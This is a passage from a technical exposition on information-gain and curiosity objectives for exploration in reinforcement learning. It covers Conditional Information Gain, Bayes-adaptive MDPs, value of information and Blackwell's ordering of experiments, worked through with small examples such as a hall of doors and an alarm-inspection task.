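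It tried all the transitions from 100 state-action pairs within about 15 episodes, or roughly 900 steps. Two other methods had tried only 40 per cent after 60 episodes. One added a bonus for transitions the agent had never made, and the other chose actions using one of ten value estimates, picked at random for each episode. The bonus was based on a perfect record of past transitions, so failing to recognise new ones cannot explain the gap. But both methods were also maximising the task reward, and the comparison measured only how much of the chain they explored.

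The agent explored the whole chain even though it sometimes planned loops, which fits the argument for replanning. After the agent tries a transition and the networks are retrained, their predictions for that transition usually agree, so the loop offers less expected gain. Noise makes this less reliable. In the version with the random trap, which slowed the agent, the networks' predictions about the trap continued to disagree, so a plan could keep counting the same apparent gain.

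In the ant maze, a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot has to learn to walk and find its way around a U-shaped maze. Shyam and colleagues' agent reached the far end in 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps, while agents that learned only from transitions they had already made got about halfway. One of these used the same disagreement score, so the difference was due largely to planning in the exploration MDP. Another planning agent, which measured the spread of whole simulated trajectories, explored more slowly than Shyam and colleagues' agent but faster than the agents without planning.

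Replanning offered less protection here because the agent retrained its 32 networks and its policy only every 25 steps, using imagined episodes of 50 steps. Until the next update, it could follow a loop whose value it had overestimated. Shyam and colleagues did not test a version that corrected for repeated information, so their results show the benefit of planning but don't measure how much the shortcut reduced it.

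### Subtracting what earlier steps explain

Joseph and colleagues developed such a correction, which they call Conditional Information Gain (CIG). It compares how the models disagree at different steps of an imagined trajectory. If they disagree at step 5 in the same way as at step 2, the agent can expect what it learns at step 2 to resolve much of the disagreement at step 5, so step 5 should get less credit.

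Suppose there are M models. For each step t, let δₖ(t) be the difference between model k's predicted next state and the average prediction. The overlap between steps j and t is

K_jt = (1/M) Σₖ δₖ(j) · δₖ(t)

The diagonal entry K_tt is the ordinary disagreement at step t. An entry for two different steps is large when each model deviates from the average in a similar direction at both. The score of a trajectory is

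log det(K + ηI)

where I is the identity matrix and η is the estimated noise, summed over all dimensions of the state. The determinant is large when the models disagree strongly at many steps and in unrelated ways.

To train a policy, the agent needs a reward for each step. A Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose, splits the score exactly. For two steps, the rewards are

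r₁ = log(K₁₁ + η)

r₂ = log(K₂₂ + η − K₁₂² / (K₁₁ + η))

The subtracted term is the part of the second disagreement that the first step already explains. With η = 1, logarithms to base 2 and a disagreement of 9 at the first step, the first reward is log₂ 10 = 3.32. If the second step repeats the first, its reward is log₂(10 − 81/10) = 0.93. An unrelated second step with a disagreement of only 3 has a reward of log₂ 4 = 2. The agent therefore prefers the unrelated step, whereas it would choose the repeat if it compared disagreement alone. These rewards measure the relative value of steps and are not numbers of bits.

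This formula relies on several approximations. A small ensemble approximates the belief, and all the models share a single noise level, assumed to be the same in every state and dimension. A single Gaussian replaces the mixture of the models' predictions. This overstates the entropy, most of all where the models disagree strongly. The calculation also holds the imagined trajectory fixed. It discounts a repeated step, but does not work out how each possible result would change the belief and the best next action.

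The last approximation addresses the limit on how much a small ensemble can learn. With five models, the full covariance of their predictions has at most four independent directions, however long the trajectory. Joseph and colleagues therefore replace the block of covariances for each pair of steps with the sum of its diagonal entries, K_jt. In their experiments, this raised the limit on independent directions from 4 to at least 800, far more than the 15 steps of an imagined trajectory.

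In return, the score is no longer a bound on information gain and can miss real overlaps. Suppose two models disagree only about the robot's horizontal position at step 1 and only about its height at step 2. With little noise, the first observation would reveal which model was right and leave nothing to learn from the second. But the two disagreements are in perpendicular directions, so K₁₂ is zero and the second step gets full credit. This is partly deliberate, because two gaps in the agent's knowledge may be unrelated even if a small ensemble makes them look like one.

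### The twelve tasks of 2026

Joseph and colleagues tested CIG in DreamerV2, a version of Dreamer, which trains its policy on imagined trajectories. They compared it with six other exploration rewards, using five runs per task. The closest of these was Plan2Explore, which uses the same five models but scores each step by disagreement alone, without subtracting overlaps. The agents never saw a task reward. The researchers counted how often the agents happened to complete the task in three grid worlds, and measured how many of the possible positions, arrangements or sub-tasks they reached in the robot environments. Five environments also had a version with a distractor, such as a floor that changed colour at random whenever the agent took a particular action.

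| Environment | Result without distractor | Result with distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rooms in a row | CIG best, with about ten times the successes of Plan2Explore | CIG best |
| Corridor with a locked room | CIG and APT about equal | CIG best |
| Maze with blocked doors and hidden keys | APT best, with about twice the successes of CIG | CIG best |
| Ant maze | CIG fastest to full coverage | CIG best |
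| Robot arm with three cubes | CIG best, by its widest margin in the robot tasks | Not tested |
| Robot arm with nine linked buttons | CIG, APT and ICM about equal | E3B × P2E best |
| Robot arm with a drawer, window, block and two buttons | Plan2Explore and random network distillation faster | Not tested |

APT rewards states that are far from others in the agent's recent data, and ICM rewards prediction error in features relevant to the agent's actions. E3B × P2E multiplies disagreement by novelty within the episode. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for why E3B × P2E won in the button puzzle. APT's win in the blocked maze is easier to explain, because even coverage suited the task of finding objects spread over a wide area. In the button puzzle, APT pressed about ten times as many buttons as CIG to discover a similar number of arrangements.

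Overall, CIG had the highest normalised score. Its estimated chance of outperforming each other method on a randomly chosen task was above 79 per cent. Its advantage over Plan2Explore was largest where consecutive steps often gave the agent the same information, as when the ant was learning to walk. There was no advantage in the drawer-and-window environment, which most methods covered quickly.

Subtracting repeated information accounts for only part of that advantage, because CIG also takes a logarithm and includes a noise term. Joseph and colleagues tested the parts separately in the ant maze. Without the subtraction, the agent still explored steadily but more slowly. When they removed the reduction to diagonal sums instead, coverage stopped growing early and did not resume. Late in training, earlier steps explained 10 to 25 per cent of the disagreement at the steps where the models disagreed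 most, and almost none elsewhere. Fixed-belief scoring therefore slowed exploration in this maze but did not prevent it.

For trajectories of 15 steps, the correction adds less than 1 per cent to the number of arithmetic operations and about 10 per cent to the running time. The computation needed for the factorisation grows with the cube of the trajectory length, so episodes of several hundred steps would need a further approximation. Joseph and colleagues measured only what the agents reached or completed while exploring, not how well the agents could use the data for a task afterwards.

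## How an objective in bits differs from a task reward

Fixed-belief scoring makes errors because it treats information gain as an ordinary reward on states and actions, and information gain does not behave like one.

| | Task reward | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | State and action | State, action and the agent's belief |
| On a repeat visit | Pays the same again | Usually yields less |
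| Amounts from separate steps | Add up on every path | Add up only on average |
| When the task changes | Changes with it | Stays the same |

### Testing the four differences

Suppose the blue room pays 1, and two agents go through door 1 together. One of them has been there before. If the room is blue, both collect 1, but only the newcomer gains a bit. It is true that *expected* task reward also depends on belief: before the trip the newcomer expects ½ and the veteran expects 1. But that dependence has a special form, which *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) states exactly. A reward ρ on beliefs is an ordinary reward if one can write it as

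ρ(b, a) = Σ b(x) r(x, a)

where x is whatever the agent cannot observe. In that paper x is a hidden state, and here the unknown transition function takes its place. The formula makes ρ linear in the belief, so a belief halfway between two others must have a reward halfway between theirs. Task reward at door 1 passes this test. It is 1 for an agent certain of the blue room, 0 for one certain of the red room, and ½ for one with even odds. Information gain fails, because the two certain agents expect 0 bits and the undecided one expects 1.

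The second difference, that bits run out, needs qualifying because a task reward can run out too, for instance if it comes from food that the agent eats. Eating the food changes the environment, so the next agent will also find the room empty, but other agents can still gain a bit that one agent has already gained. Bits run out only if the transition function stays fixed. If someone might swap the rooms overnight, door 1 would be worth checking again each morning.

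The third difference is that the information gains realised at each step add up to the overall gain only on average. If a designer rewards an agent for each of these gains, the total reward may therefore far exceed the information the agent ends up with.

Finally, if the red room starts to pay instead of the blue one, door 4 becomes the best choice, but every door yields as many bits as before because the agent knows what each room pays. If it had to learn the rewards as well, the payments would also be observations, and the bits could depend on how the payments were distributed. Even then, information need not follow reward. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of three slot machines with average payoffs of 0.6, 0.5 and −1 and the same Gaussian noise. A pull of any machine is equally informative, so an agent that maximises information gain keeps pulling the third machine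 at a steady rate, long after it is clearly the worst. For a good reward-seeking learner, the number of such pulls would grow only logarithmically with time.

### Is this reward maximisation after all?

A critic could reply that the differences disappear if the state includes the agent's belief. If the state is the pair (s, b) of physical state and belief, and the reward is the expected information gain EIG(s, a; b), then an agent that maximises information gain is also maximising expected return.

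Most of this argument is right, because the curiosity value obeys a Bellman equation on these pairs. Seeking information therefore has the same mathematical form as maximising reward, so planning algorithms written for rewards can also be applied to information gain measured in bits.

However, we learn little about what an agent values from the fact that its objective can be written as a reward. If the state may include the agent's whole history, we can write any objective that averages a score over histories this way. An agent that wanted to see the two colours alternate would also be a reward maximiser in this sense.

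No task reward attached to the original states and actions produces the same preferences as information gain. Consider three plans for two trips: door 1 then door 3 (1.279 bits), door 1 twice (1 bit), and door 3 twice (0.476 bits). Suppose a visit to door 1 earns r₁ on average and a visit to door 3 earns r₃. Ranking the mixed plan above two visits to door 1 requires r₁ + r₃ > 2r₁, so r₃ > r₁. Ranking it above two visits to door 3 requires r₁ + r₃ > 2r₃, so r₁ > r₃. No pair of numbers satisfies both. Letting the reward depend on the colour of the room doesn't help, because an agent planning both trips in advance gives the two colours the same odds on each trip.

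A better version of the objection adds a final exam. After exploring, the agent reports its belief about the transition function, and an examiner who knows the true function rewards it using the logarithmic score for forecasts. Exploration raises that score on average by the expected information gain, so maximising bits is the same as maximising reward on this one task. But unlike a task that gives reward for blue rooms, the exam rewards knowledge of every part of the environment, whether or not the agent could ever use it.

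### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

The pair of state and belief is also the right state for an agent that cares only about task reward. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the Bayes-adaptive MDP with the full history in place of the belief, which comes to the same thing because the history determines the belief. The reward is the task reward, averaged over the belief if the agent is unsure of it. With k steps left and no discounting, the best expected return is

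V_k(s, b) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a; b) V_k₋₁(s′, b′)]

The only change from the recursion for information gain is the first term, which is now r(s, a) instead of EIG(s, a; b). The agent is no longer rewarded directly for learning, but learning still affects the plan through b′, because an agent that knows more can choose better actions later.

In a small example from the blog post *Emergent Exploration*, an agent starts in state A, which gives no reward, and can stay or move at each step. State B gives the same reward for every step that ends there, either 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the agent moves to B and receives 1, it stays and collects L over L steps. If it receives −1, it returns to A and its total is −1. The expected return from trying B is ½(L − 1), compared with 0 for never leaving A. An agent that maximises expected return therefore explores whenever it has more than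 one step, without being instructed to.

In the hall, we can work out exactly when such an agent stops exploring. Suppose the blue room gives a reward of 1 and the agent has found that door 1 leads to the red room. Doors 2 and 3 both have an expected reward of ½, so a first trip through door 3 loses no expected reward. If that trip ends in the red room, door 3's expected reward falls to ⅓, and trying it again means giving up ⅙ on average. Solving the recursion backwards shows that another try is worthwhile only if at least 11 trips remain. Otherwise, the agent uses door 2 from then on. An agent maximising bits would go back to door 3 on every trip, because it has nothing left to learn anywhere else.

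Stopping can be the right decision and still leave the agent with the worse door. After that one red room, there is a 1 in 4 chance that q is above ½, which would make door 3 better than door 2. Lidayan and colleagues make the general point that a Bayes-optimal agent does not always find the best policy for its environment, because it explores only when it expects exploration to raise its return.

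In *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) conclude that Bayesian agents face no dilemma between exploration and exploitation. The agent in the hall still weighs a loss of ⅙ now against possible gains later, but both are amounts of expected reward, so it doesn't need a separate rule for how much to explore. The difficulty is instead computational, and Fellows and colleagues list three obstacles: maintaining a belief about the dynamics, averaging predictions over that belief, and planning for every possible history.

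### What a bit is worth

The value of information is the increase in expected task reward that an observation brings by improving later choices. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, who credit the idea to Howard's work of 1966, use it to direct exploration in an unknown MDP. For a single observation o before a single choice of action a, it is

value = E[maxₐ E(r | a, o)] − maxₐ E(r | a)

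The first term is the average reward of an agent that sees o before choosing, and the second is the reward of an agent that chooses without seeing o.

Suppose the agent may make one unrewarded trial visit before choosing a door for a single rewarded trip, and that the reward is 1 for the blue room and 0 for the red room. Without the trial visit, its best expected reward is ½. If it tries door 1 and finds the blue room, it chooses door 1 again and gets 1. If it finds the red room, it chooses door 2 and gets ½ on average. Its expected reward is therefore 0.75, so the visit adds 0.25. If it tries door 3 instead and finds the blue room, its estimate of the chance that door 3 leads to the blue room rises to ⅔, and it chooses door 3 again. If it finds the red room, it chooses door 2. Its expected reward is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ½ = 0.583, so this visit adds 0.083.

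The table also includes a new door that always leads to the same room, which is equally likely to be any of 64 further rooms. None of these rooms gives any reward.

| Free visit to | Expected information gain | Value if blue pays 1 | Value if red pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door 3 | 0.279 bits | 0.083 | 0 |
| Door 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 64-room door | 6 bits | 0 | 0 |

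If the task rewards red, the agent can guarantee a reward of 1 by choosing door 4, so nothing it sees elsewhere can improve its choice. The 64-room door provides the most information but is useless for both tasks. Even among useful observations, the gain in expected reward per bit varies. When the task rewards blue, the gain is 0.25 per bit at door 1 and about 0.30 at door 3.

Information has value for a reward-maximising agent only if it changes the agent's choice. Dearden and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. The agent can learn that an option it would have passed over is the best one, or that the option it was about to take is worse than another. Door 1 illustrates both. If the agent would otherwise have chosen door 2, the visit helps when the room is blue. If it would otherwise have chosen door 1, the visit helps when the room is red, because the agent avoids a wasted trip.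 The average gain is 0.25 in either case.

This explains why extra visits can add bits without adding value. These are the results of several free visits to door 3 before the one trip that counts:

| Free visit to door 3 | Expected information gain | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.279 bits | 0.083 |
| Second | 0.197 bits | 0 |
| Third | 0.153 bits | 0.017 |

A second visit to door 3 cannot give the agent a reason to change doors. After one blue room, it can raise the estimate to ¾ or lower it to ½, which only ties with door 2. After one red room, it can at best return the estimate to ½, which is again a tie. A third visit can matter because it can break the tie. With unlimited visits, the agent would gain an unlimited number of bits and learn q exactly, but for this task that would be worth only 0.125, half as much as the single bit at door 1.

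Dearden and colleagues call that figure of 0.125 the value of perfect information, and use it as an upper limit on what one more observation can be worth, ignoring any exploration afterwards. Their agent draws a set of possible MDPs from its belief and solves each one to get a range of possible long-run values for every action. It then takes the action with the highest sum of expected value and value of perfect information. As the agent becomes confident about the long-run values, the value of perfect information shrinks towards zero and the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

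Lidayan and colleagues use the same phrase for a slightly different quantity, the change in the agent's prospects since it had only its prior. Watching television may add information, but this value stays at zero if the information cannot raise the return. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value, because less of the maze is left to search. Bad news has negative value on this definition, since an agent that learns that state B gives a reward of −1 has worse prospects than it thought. On Howard's definition the same news is valuable, because it stops the agent from going back to B. The two definitions agree on average if making the observation does not itself reduce the return. Changes in prospects add up along a path but can be negative, as with the fall in entropy when measuring a realised information gain. Howard's measure, the improvement in a choice, behaves like the divergence,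 which is never negative but does not add up.

The rule that free information never has negative expected value assumes the agent has definite probabilities and updates them correctly. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that under ambiguity, where information does not come with well-specified probabilities, its value can be negative, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity.

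Washburn, in *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, uses a military example to show how bits differ from value. A commander sees a tank that is hostile with probability 0.9 and friendly with probability 0.1, and its serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. Learning whether the number is odd yields 1 bit and learning whose tank it is yields only 0.469 bits, but only the second matters for the decision to shoot. Washburn adds that information has no value unless the decision-maker can act on it. To be at least as valuable as another in every task, an observation must pass a stricter test than a count of bits, David Blackwell's comparison of experiments. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) build on that comparison in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*.

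Information gain can still be useful to an agent with a task. Washburn concedes that it is not always obvious which information is relevant. The value of information is also hard to calculate. In one of Washburn's examples, a weather forecast was worth 20.3 because it raised the expected score of an air campaign from 119.4 to 139.7. Even with only three kinds of weather and three possible forecasts, the analysts had to evaluate 18 combinations of forecast, plan and weather. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), exploring for the value of information is optimal in theory for a reward maximiser, but the exact calculation is intractable and few researchers have tried to approximate it directly. Information gain in bits is easier to compute and does not require specifying the task in advance.

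### Information as a means

On one view, information is valuable only for the reward it helps an agent collect. The Bayes-adaptive MDP formalises this view exactly. Its practical weakness, according to *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025), is that a reward on states deals with uncertainty only indirectly. An agent may have to take many unrewarded steps before its knowledge leads to any reward, which makes it hard to learn that those steps were worthwhile.

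Ambrogioni (2021), in *Knowledge is Reward*, tries to fix this by paying the agent for useful information as soon as it arrives. Draw two environments independently from the belief, one to act in and one to act on, and let the agent follow the policy that is optimal for the second while living in the first. The average return vᶜ over such pairs measures how well the agent would do if it stopped learning and trusted a random guess drawn from its belief. Ambrogioni then replaces the task reward r with

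r + γvᶜ(s′, b′) − vᶜ(s, b)

In the example with one free visit, vᶜ starts at ½. Finding the blue room behind door 1 raises it to 1, and finding the red room leaves it at ½, so the agent immediately receives the visit's full value of 0.25 on average. It receives nothing for visiting the 64-room door. For visiting door 3, it receives only 0.021 of the visit's 0.083 value, because an agent that trusts a random guess makes poor use of weak evidence. It has to learn the rest in the usual way.

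The theory of Lidayan and colleagues explains why such bonuses are harmless. They consider bonuses of the form γφ(new) − φ(old), where φ is any score for the agent's state and history. Over an endless run with discount factor γ, the intermediate terms cancel. If φ does not grow too fast, the discounted bonuses add up to −φ(start) whatever the agent does, so they cannot change which policy is best. They also prove that this is the only form of bonus guaranteed to be harmless in every Bayes-adaptive MDP. Ambrogioni's bonus has this form, with φ = vᶜ.

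If an agent receives the plain fall in entropy as a bonus for information gain, the entropy terms in its total return cancel only when the discount factor γ is 1. When γ is below 1, the agent may give up task reward to learn early, so the bonus no longer serves only to help it find the best policy for the task. Theorems about regret address how much task reward the agent can lose this way.

### Information as a separate aim

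Erik Peterson and Timothy Verstynen reject the idea that an agent should seek information only to gain reward. They conjecture that the dilemma between exploration and exploitation results from combining two different aims into one objective, and that an agent can instead pursue information and reward as independent objectives, following whichever currently has the greater value. In the hall, such an agent might go through the 64-room door just for the information and then return to earning reward. But to decide which value is greater, it has to compare 6 bits with a payment of 1. The task does not define an exchange rate, so the designer must choose one, which determines how much reward the agent gives up.

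*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) likewise does not assume that curiosity should help an agent find the policy with the highest return. It suggests that curiosity may be most interesting when the learner has no lasting objective, in which case there is no task by which to judge the value of the bits gained.

People seem to value information for more than its use. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* reports that participants preferred information even when choosing it was not the best way to earn money. It suggests that this habit may be adaptive outside the laboratory, where the usefulness of information is often too hard to calculate. This explanation supports the view that information and reward are separate aims, as a description of how people choose. As a justification for seeking information,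 it relies on the first view, because the habit is adaptive only if the information eventually turns out to be useful.

### Measures in between

Leike's exploration potential measures how much an agent still has to learn, counting only what bears on acting well. For each candidate environment ν, take the policy that would be optimal there. Compare the value this policy would have in ν with the agent's current estimate V̂ of its value, and average the gap over the belief:

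EP = Σ b(ν) |V_ν(π*_ν) − V̂(π*_ν)|

With one rewarded trip and a reward of 1 for blue, the exploration potential of the hall starts at 0.3125. A free visit to door 1 lowers it to 0.0625 on average, a visit to door 3 lowers it only to 0.299, and a visit to the 64-room door leaves it unchanged. Exploration potential is measured in units of reward, but the drop after a visit does not equal the visit's value of information. The visit to door 3 has a value of information of 0.083 but lowers the potential by only 0.013.

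Leike proves that an agent learns to act optimally if its exploration potential goes to zero, it eventually stops exploring and follows its estimates, and those estimates become accurate for the policy it follows. Conversely, if each environment has a clearly unique best policy, an agent that learns to act optimally in every candidate environment must drive the potential to zero. This can fail when two policies tie for best. In the hall, if the red room gives the reward and door 1 leads there, doors 1 and 4 are equally good. An agent that always uses door 4 acts optimally, but the potential stays above zero if the formula happens to use door 1 as the optimal policy for that candidate.

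An agent can also use the measure to choose its actions, taking whichever it expects to lower the potential most. Leike tested this on four slot machines that paid out with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. After 10,000 steps, the agent had lower average regret than UCB1, a standard algorithm that favours options with uncertain payoffs, but it did not beat two other established methods. Leike expects it to do poorly at earning reward in more complex environments such as MDPs.

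Another measure of this kind is the information gained about which policy is optimal. If blue is rewarded, visiting door 1 yields 1 bit about which door is best, and visiting the 64-room door yields none. Leike notes that eliminating uncertainty about the optimal policy is also necessary and sufficient for learning to act optimally, but that the measure is not on the scale of rewards, which makes it harder to weigh against the reward lost by exploring.

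### The information in an optimal policy

An observer who knows an agent's task but not its environment can learn about the environment from the optimal policy. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove that in an environment with n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits about the transition function. The result assumes that the observer starts with a uniform prior over all transition functions, and that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. It holds for any non-constant task reward on states, and for finite, discounted and time-averaged returns.

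There are mⁿ such policies. In each state where two of them choose different actions, we can swap the effects of those actions. This turns every environment where the first policy is optimal into one where the second is, without changing the volume of the set, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Exact ties occupy zero volume, because the difference between two policies' returns is an analytic function of the transition probabilities and is not zero everywhere. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the set of possible environments to 1/mⁿ of its volume, which is a gain of log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits. With three states and four actions, that is 6 bits.

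The number is the same for every such reward because the prior is symmetric across actions. In the hall, the agent already knows that the doors differ, so the result does not apply. If blue is rewarded, the best door is door 1 with probability ½ and doors 2 and 3 with probability ¼ each, so learning which is best yields 1.5 bits. If red is rewarded, door 4 is always a best choice, so an observer learns nothing from seeing an optimal agent use it.

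The bits that an observer learns from an optimal policy are separate from the bits that an exploration policy gathers. An agent can expect to gain about 4.4 bits about q from a thousand visits to door 3. But if it knows that door 1 leads to the red room, its choice between doors 2 and 3 reveals only whether it thinks q is above ½. A designer could also install an optimal policy in an agent that has never explored and keeps no model of its surroundings, and an observer who knew that the policy was optimal would still learn n log₂ m bits from it. Harwood and colleagues say that their result does not show what form an agent's internal model takes. They also leave open how much a nearly optimal policy would reveal, which is the more relevant case for an agent that had to learn its environment from experience.

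## Whether the policy that gains the most bits has learned the most

Counting bits ranks any two policies, even when they learn about unrelated things. The 64-room door yields more bits than door 1 but doesn't help the agent find blue rooms. It would be the better choice if the task were to name the room behind it. To say that one policy has learned more than another, whatever the agent does next, we need a comparison that holds for every task.

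### Blackwell's comparison

In statistics, an experiment is a set of probability distributions over results, one for each possible world, which here means each candidate transition function. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied two ways of comparing them. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, whatever the decision, anyone using B could do at least as well in every world by using A. A is sufficient for B if someone with only A's results can process them to imitate B's. The processing may involve chance, but it must follow the same rule in every world, because the person doing it does not know which world is true.

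An agent that visits door 3 twice can imitate a single visit by ignoring the second room. An agent with a clear view through door 1 can imitate a view that shows the wrong colour one time in ten by misreporting the colour one time in ten. If A is sufficient for B, it is at least as useful as B, because an agent with A's results can generate a result for B and act on that. The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it for two possible worlds in 1951. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many results, and extends it to experiments without that restriction.

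If A can imitate B, then A yields at least as many bits, because processing cannot add information. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) shows that the reverse does not hold, so A can yield at least as many bits as B without being able to imitate it. We can restate the paper's example as a search for a prize, which is in the left box with probability ⅜, in the right box with probability ¼, and otherwise in neither. A location signal always reads "right" if the prize is in the right box. Otherwise, it reads "left" with probability ⅔ and "right" with probability ⅓. A presence signal indicates whether there is a prize, but when the prize is in the left box, it wrongly indicates that there is none with probability ⅓.

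| Signal | Information about the prize | Chance of finding the prize by opening one box | Chance of correctly saying whether there is a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Location | 0.311 bits | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Presence | 0.656 bits | 0.375 | 0.875 |

The presence signal carries twice as many bits as the location signal but is no help in choosing a box, and the location signal is no help in the other task. Neither signal can be simulated from the other, so Blackwell's comparison does not rank them.

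In many pairs of experiments, the one that yields more bits is less useful for some decision. Blackwell gives the example of an experiment whose result is positive with probability 0, ½ and 1 in three worlds. It can imitate another positive-or-negative experiment only if that experiment's probability of a positive result in the second world is exactly halfway between those in the other two, so it cannot imitate one with probabilities 0.49, 0.5 and 0.52. If the three worlds are equally likely, the first experiment yields 0.67 bits and the second only 0.0004, yet the second is more useful for some decision.

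Repeating two kinds of observation can change which one gains more bits. Suppose an agent can look behind door 1 through a peephole, which shows the true colour half the time and nothing otherwise, or through a dirty window, which always shows a colour but the right one only nine times in ten. One look yields 0.5 bits through the peephole and 0.531 through the window, but two looks yield 0.75 and 0.742. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) discuss this case, which they credit to Azrieli, in *Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples*. A single look through the peephole cannot imitate one through the window, but a large enough number of looks can imitate the same number through the window. For two possible worlds, they prove that, borderline cases aside, enough repetitions of one experiment can imitate the same number of repetitions of another exactly when the first has the higher Rényi divergence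 at every order. The KL divergence is only one of these Rényi divergences.

Cheng and Kim (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, treat agreement with Blackwell's order as the basic requirement for a measure of information. A measure that averages a function of the final belief meets this requirement exactly when the function is convex, meaning that its value at a mixture of two beliefs is never above the same mixture of its values at each. Negative entropy is convex, so the number of bits gained qualifies, as does the best expected reward in any given task. These measures agree on every pair that Blackwell's order can rank, but they can disagree on other pairs, as with the prize.

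### Comparing policies by what they can imitate

Viteri and colleagues apply this comparison to exploration. If an agent follows a policy π for t steps, each possible world gives a probability distribution over the resulting histories, so π and t define an experiment. They ask whether someone with π's history could imitate the history that another policy ρ would have produced from the beginning in the same world.

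A decoder is a rule, possibly random, that turns one history into another without being told which world is true. The imitation error is

δ = min over decoders of [max over worlds of d(imitated history, ρ's history)]

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, replacing ρ's history with the imitation lowers the best expected payoff by at most δ. Policy π is at least as good as ρ if, for every length of ρ's history, the error approaches zero as π's history grows. It strictly dominates ρ if the reverse is false.

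In the hall with four doors, a policy that uses door 1 once and door 3 from then on can imitate every other policy. Its history shows which room is behind door 1 and determines q to any desired precision, and the decoder can simulate doors 2 and 4 without any visits to them. A policy that uses only door 3 cannot imitate a visit to door 1, and its error stays at ½ however long it runs. The criterion therefore distinguishes these two policies, although both gain an unlimited number of bits in total. It does not take speed into account, so a policy that wastes its first thousand trips on door 2 and then does the same as the best policy counts as equally good.

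Sometimes no policy can imitate all the others. Suppose an agent can read only one of two unknown bits and observes nothing else. If it reads the first bit with probability s, its error in imitating a policy that always reads the first is (1 − s)/2, and its error in imitating one that always reads the second is s/2. Lowering one error raises the other, so no choice of s dominates another. If the bits are independent and fair, every choice of s has an expected information gain of 1 bit.

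### Inspecting the alarm or playing with the display

Viteri and colleagues designed an environment in which an agent can see a great deal without learning anything. A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. If it inspects, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays blank. If it plays, it gets no report, but the display stays on and shows a digit set by the agent's buttons and a colour set by a fair coin. The agent already knows how the display works. After either choice, display steps alternate with alarm steps, at which the agent observes whether the alarm rings.

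Inspecting strictly dominates playing. From an inspecting agent's history, a decoder can copy the alarm observations and generate the display's output from the known rule. A playing agent's history is not enough to imitate the report. However long the alarm has been silent, it may ring later or never ring, and the decoder must respond the same way in both cases, so its error is at least ½ in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2 at every later time.

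Several of the objectives compared earlier favour playing:

- **Count bonus.** The agent earns 1/√N for the Nth occurrence of an observation. An agent that inspects sees at most two observations other than "zero", so it earns at most 2√H + 2 over H steps. By playing, it can see a wider mix and earn at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4, which is more whenever H is 64 or above.
- **Surprisal.** The colour is worth 1 bit at every display step, and a blank display is worth nothing. The agent plays whatever the discount factor.
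- **Empowerment.** The agent controls the digit, which is worth 1 bit at each display step. This again favours playing, both with discounting and for the long-run average.

Viteri and colleagues find similar failures in separate small MDPs. One objective rewards the entropy of the agent's actions plus the entropy of the next states. In their example, one action reveals an unknown bit and the other leads to one of two states at random. The objective is highest when these three results are equally likely, so the agent reads the bit only a third of the time. In another example, an agent rewarded for the entropy of visited states never reads the bit.

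Information gain favours inspection at every finite horizon and for every discount factor below 1. Suppose the prior gives probability ½ to an alarm that never rings, ¼ to one that rings at the first alarm step, ⅛ to the second, and so on. The total uncertainty is then 2 bits, and the expected information gain so far is:

| Alarm steps observed | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.811 |
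| 5 | 1.969 | 1.868 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 1.993 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2 |

At any finite time, inspection has gained more bits than playing, and discounting favours it because its bits arrive sooner. But an agent that keeps playing eventually hears any alarm that rings, and after a long silence it becomes almost certain that none will. Its expected remaining uncertainty therefore shrinks to zero. Over an unlimited future, every policy gains the same total of 2 bits, so an agent maximising that total has no reason to inspect.

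Whether this tie is a defect depends on how much one trusts the prior. After ten silent alarm steps, a playing agent assigns a probability of only about 0.1 per cent to the alarm still ringing, so by its own estimate the missing report is worth very little. Viteri and colleagues require a small error in every world, including those in which the alarm rings much later. That standard suits someone who wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior, but it gives full weight to worlds to which the agent assigns extremely low probability.

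### Three bits in stages or four at once

A different problem arises when the reward measures how far the agent's belief moves at each step. Another example by Viteri and colleagues has sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One opening action reveals all four bits at once, and it strictly dominates the other, which reveals the first three one at a time and never the fourth.

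They compare information gain with three rewards based on the change in each world's probability from p to p′. The Brier reward adds up (p′ − p)², the absolute reward adds up |p′ − p|, and the Hellinger reward adds up (√p′ − √p)². These are the undiscounted totals:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Brier | 0.938 | 0.438 |
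| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |
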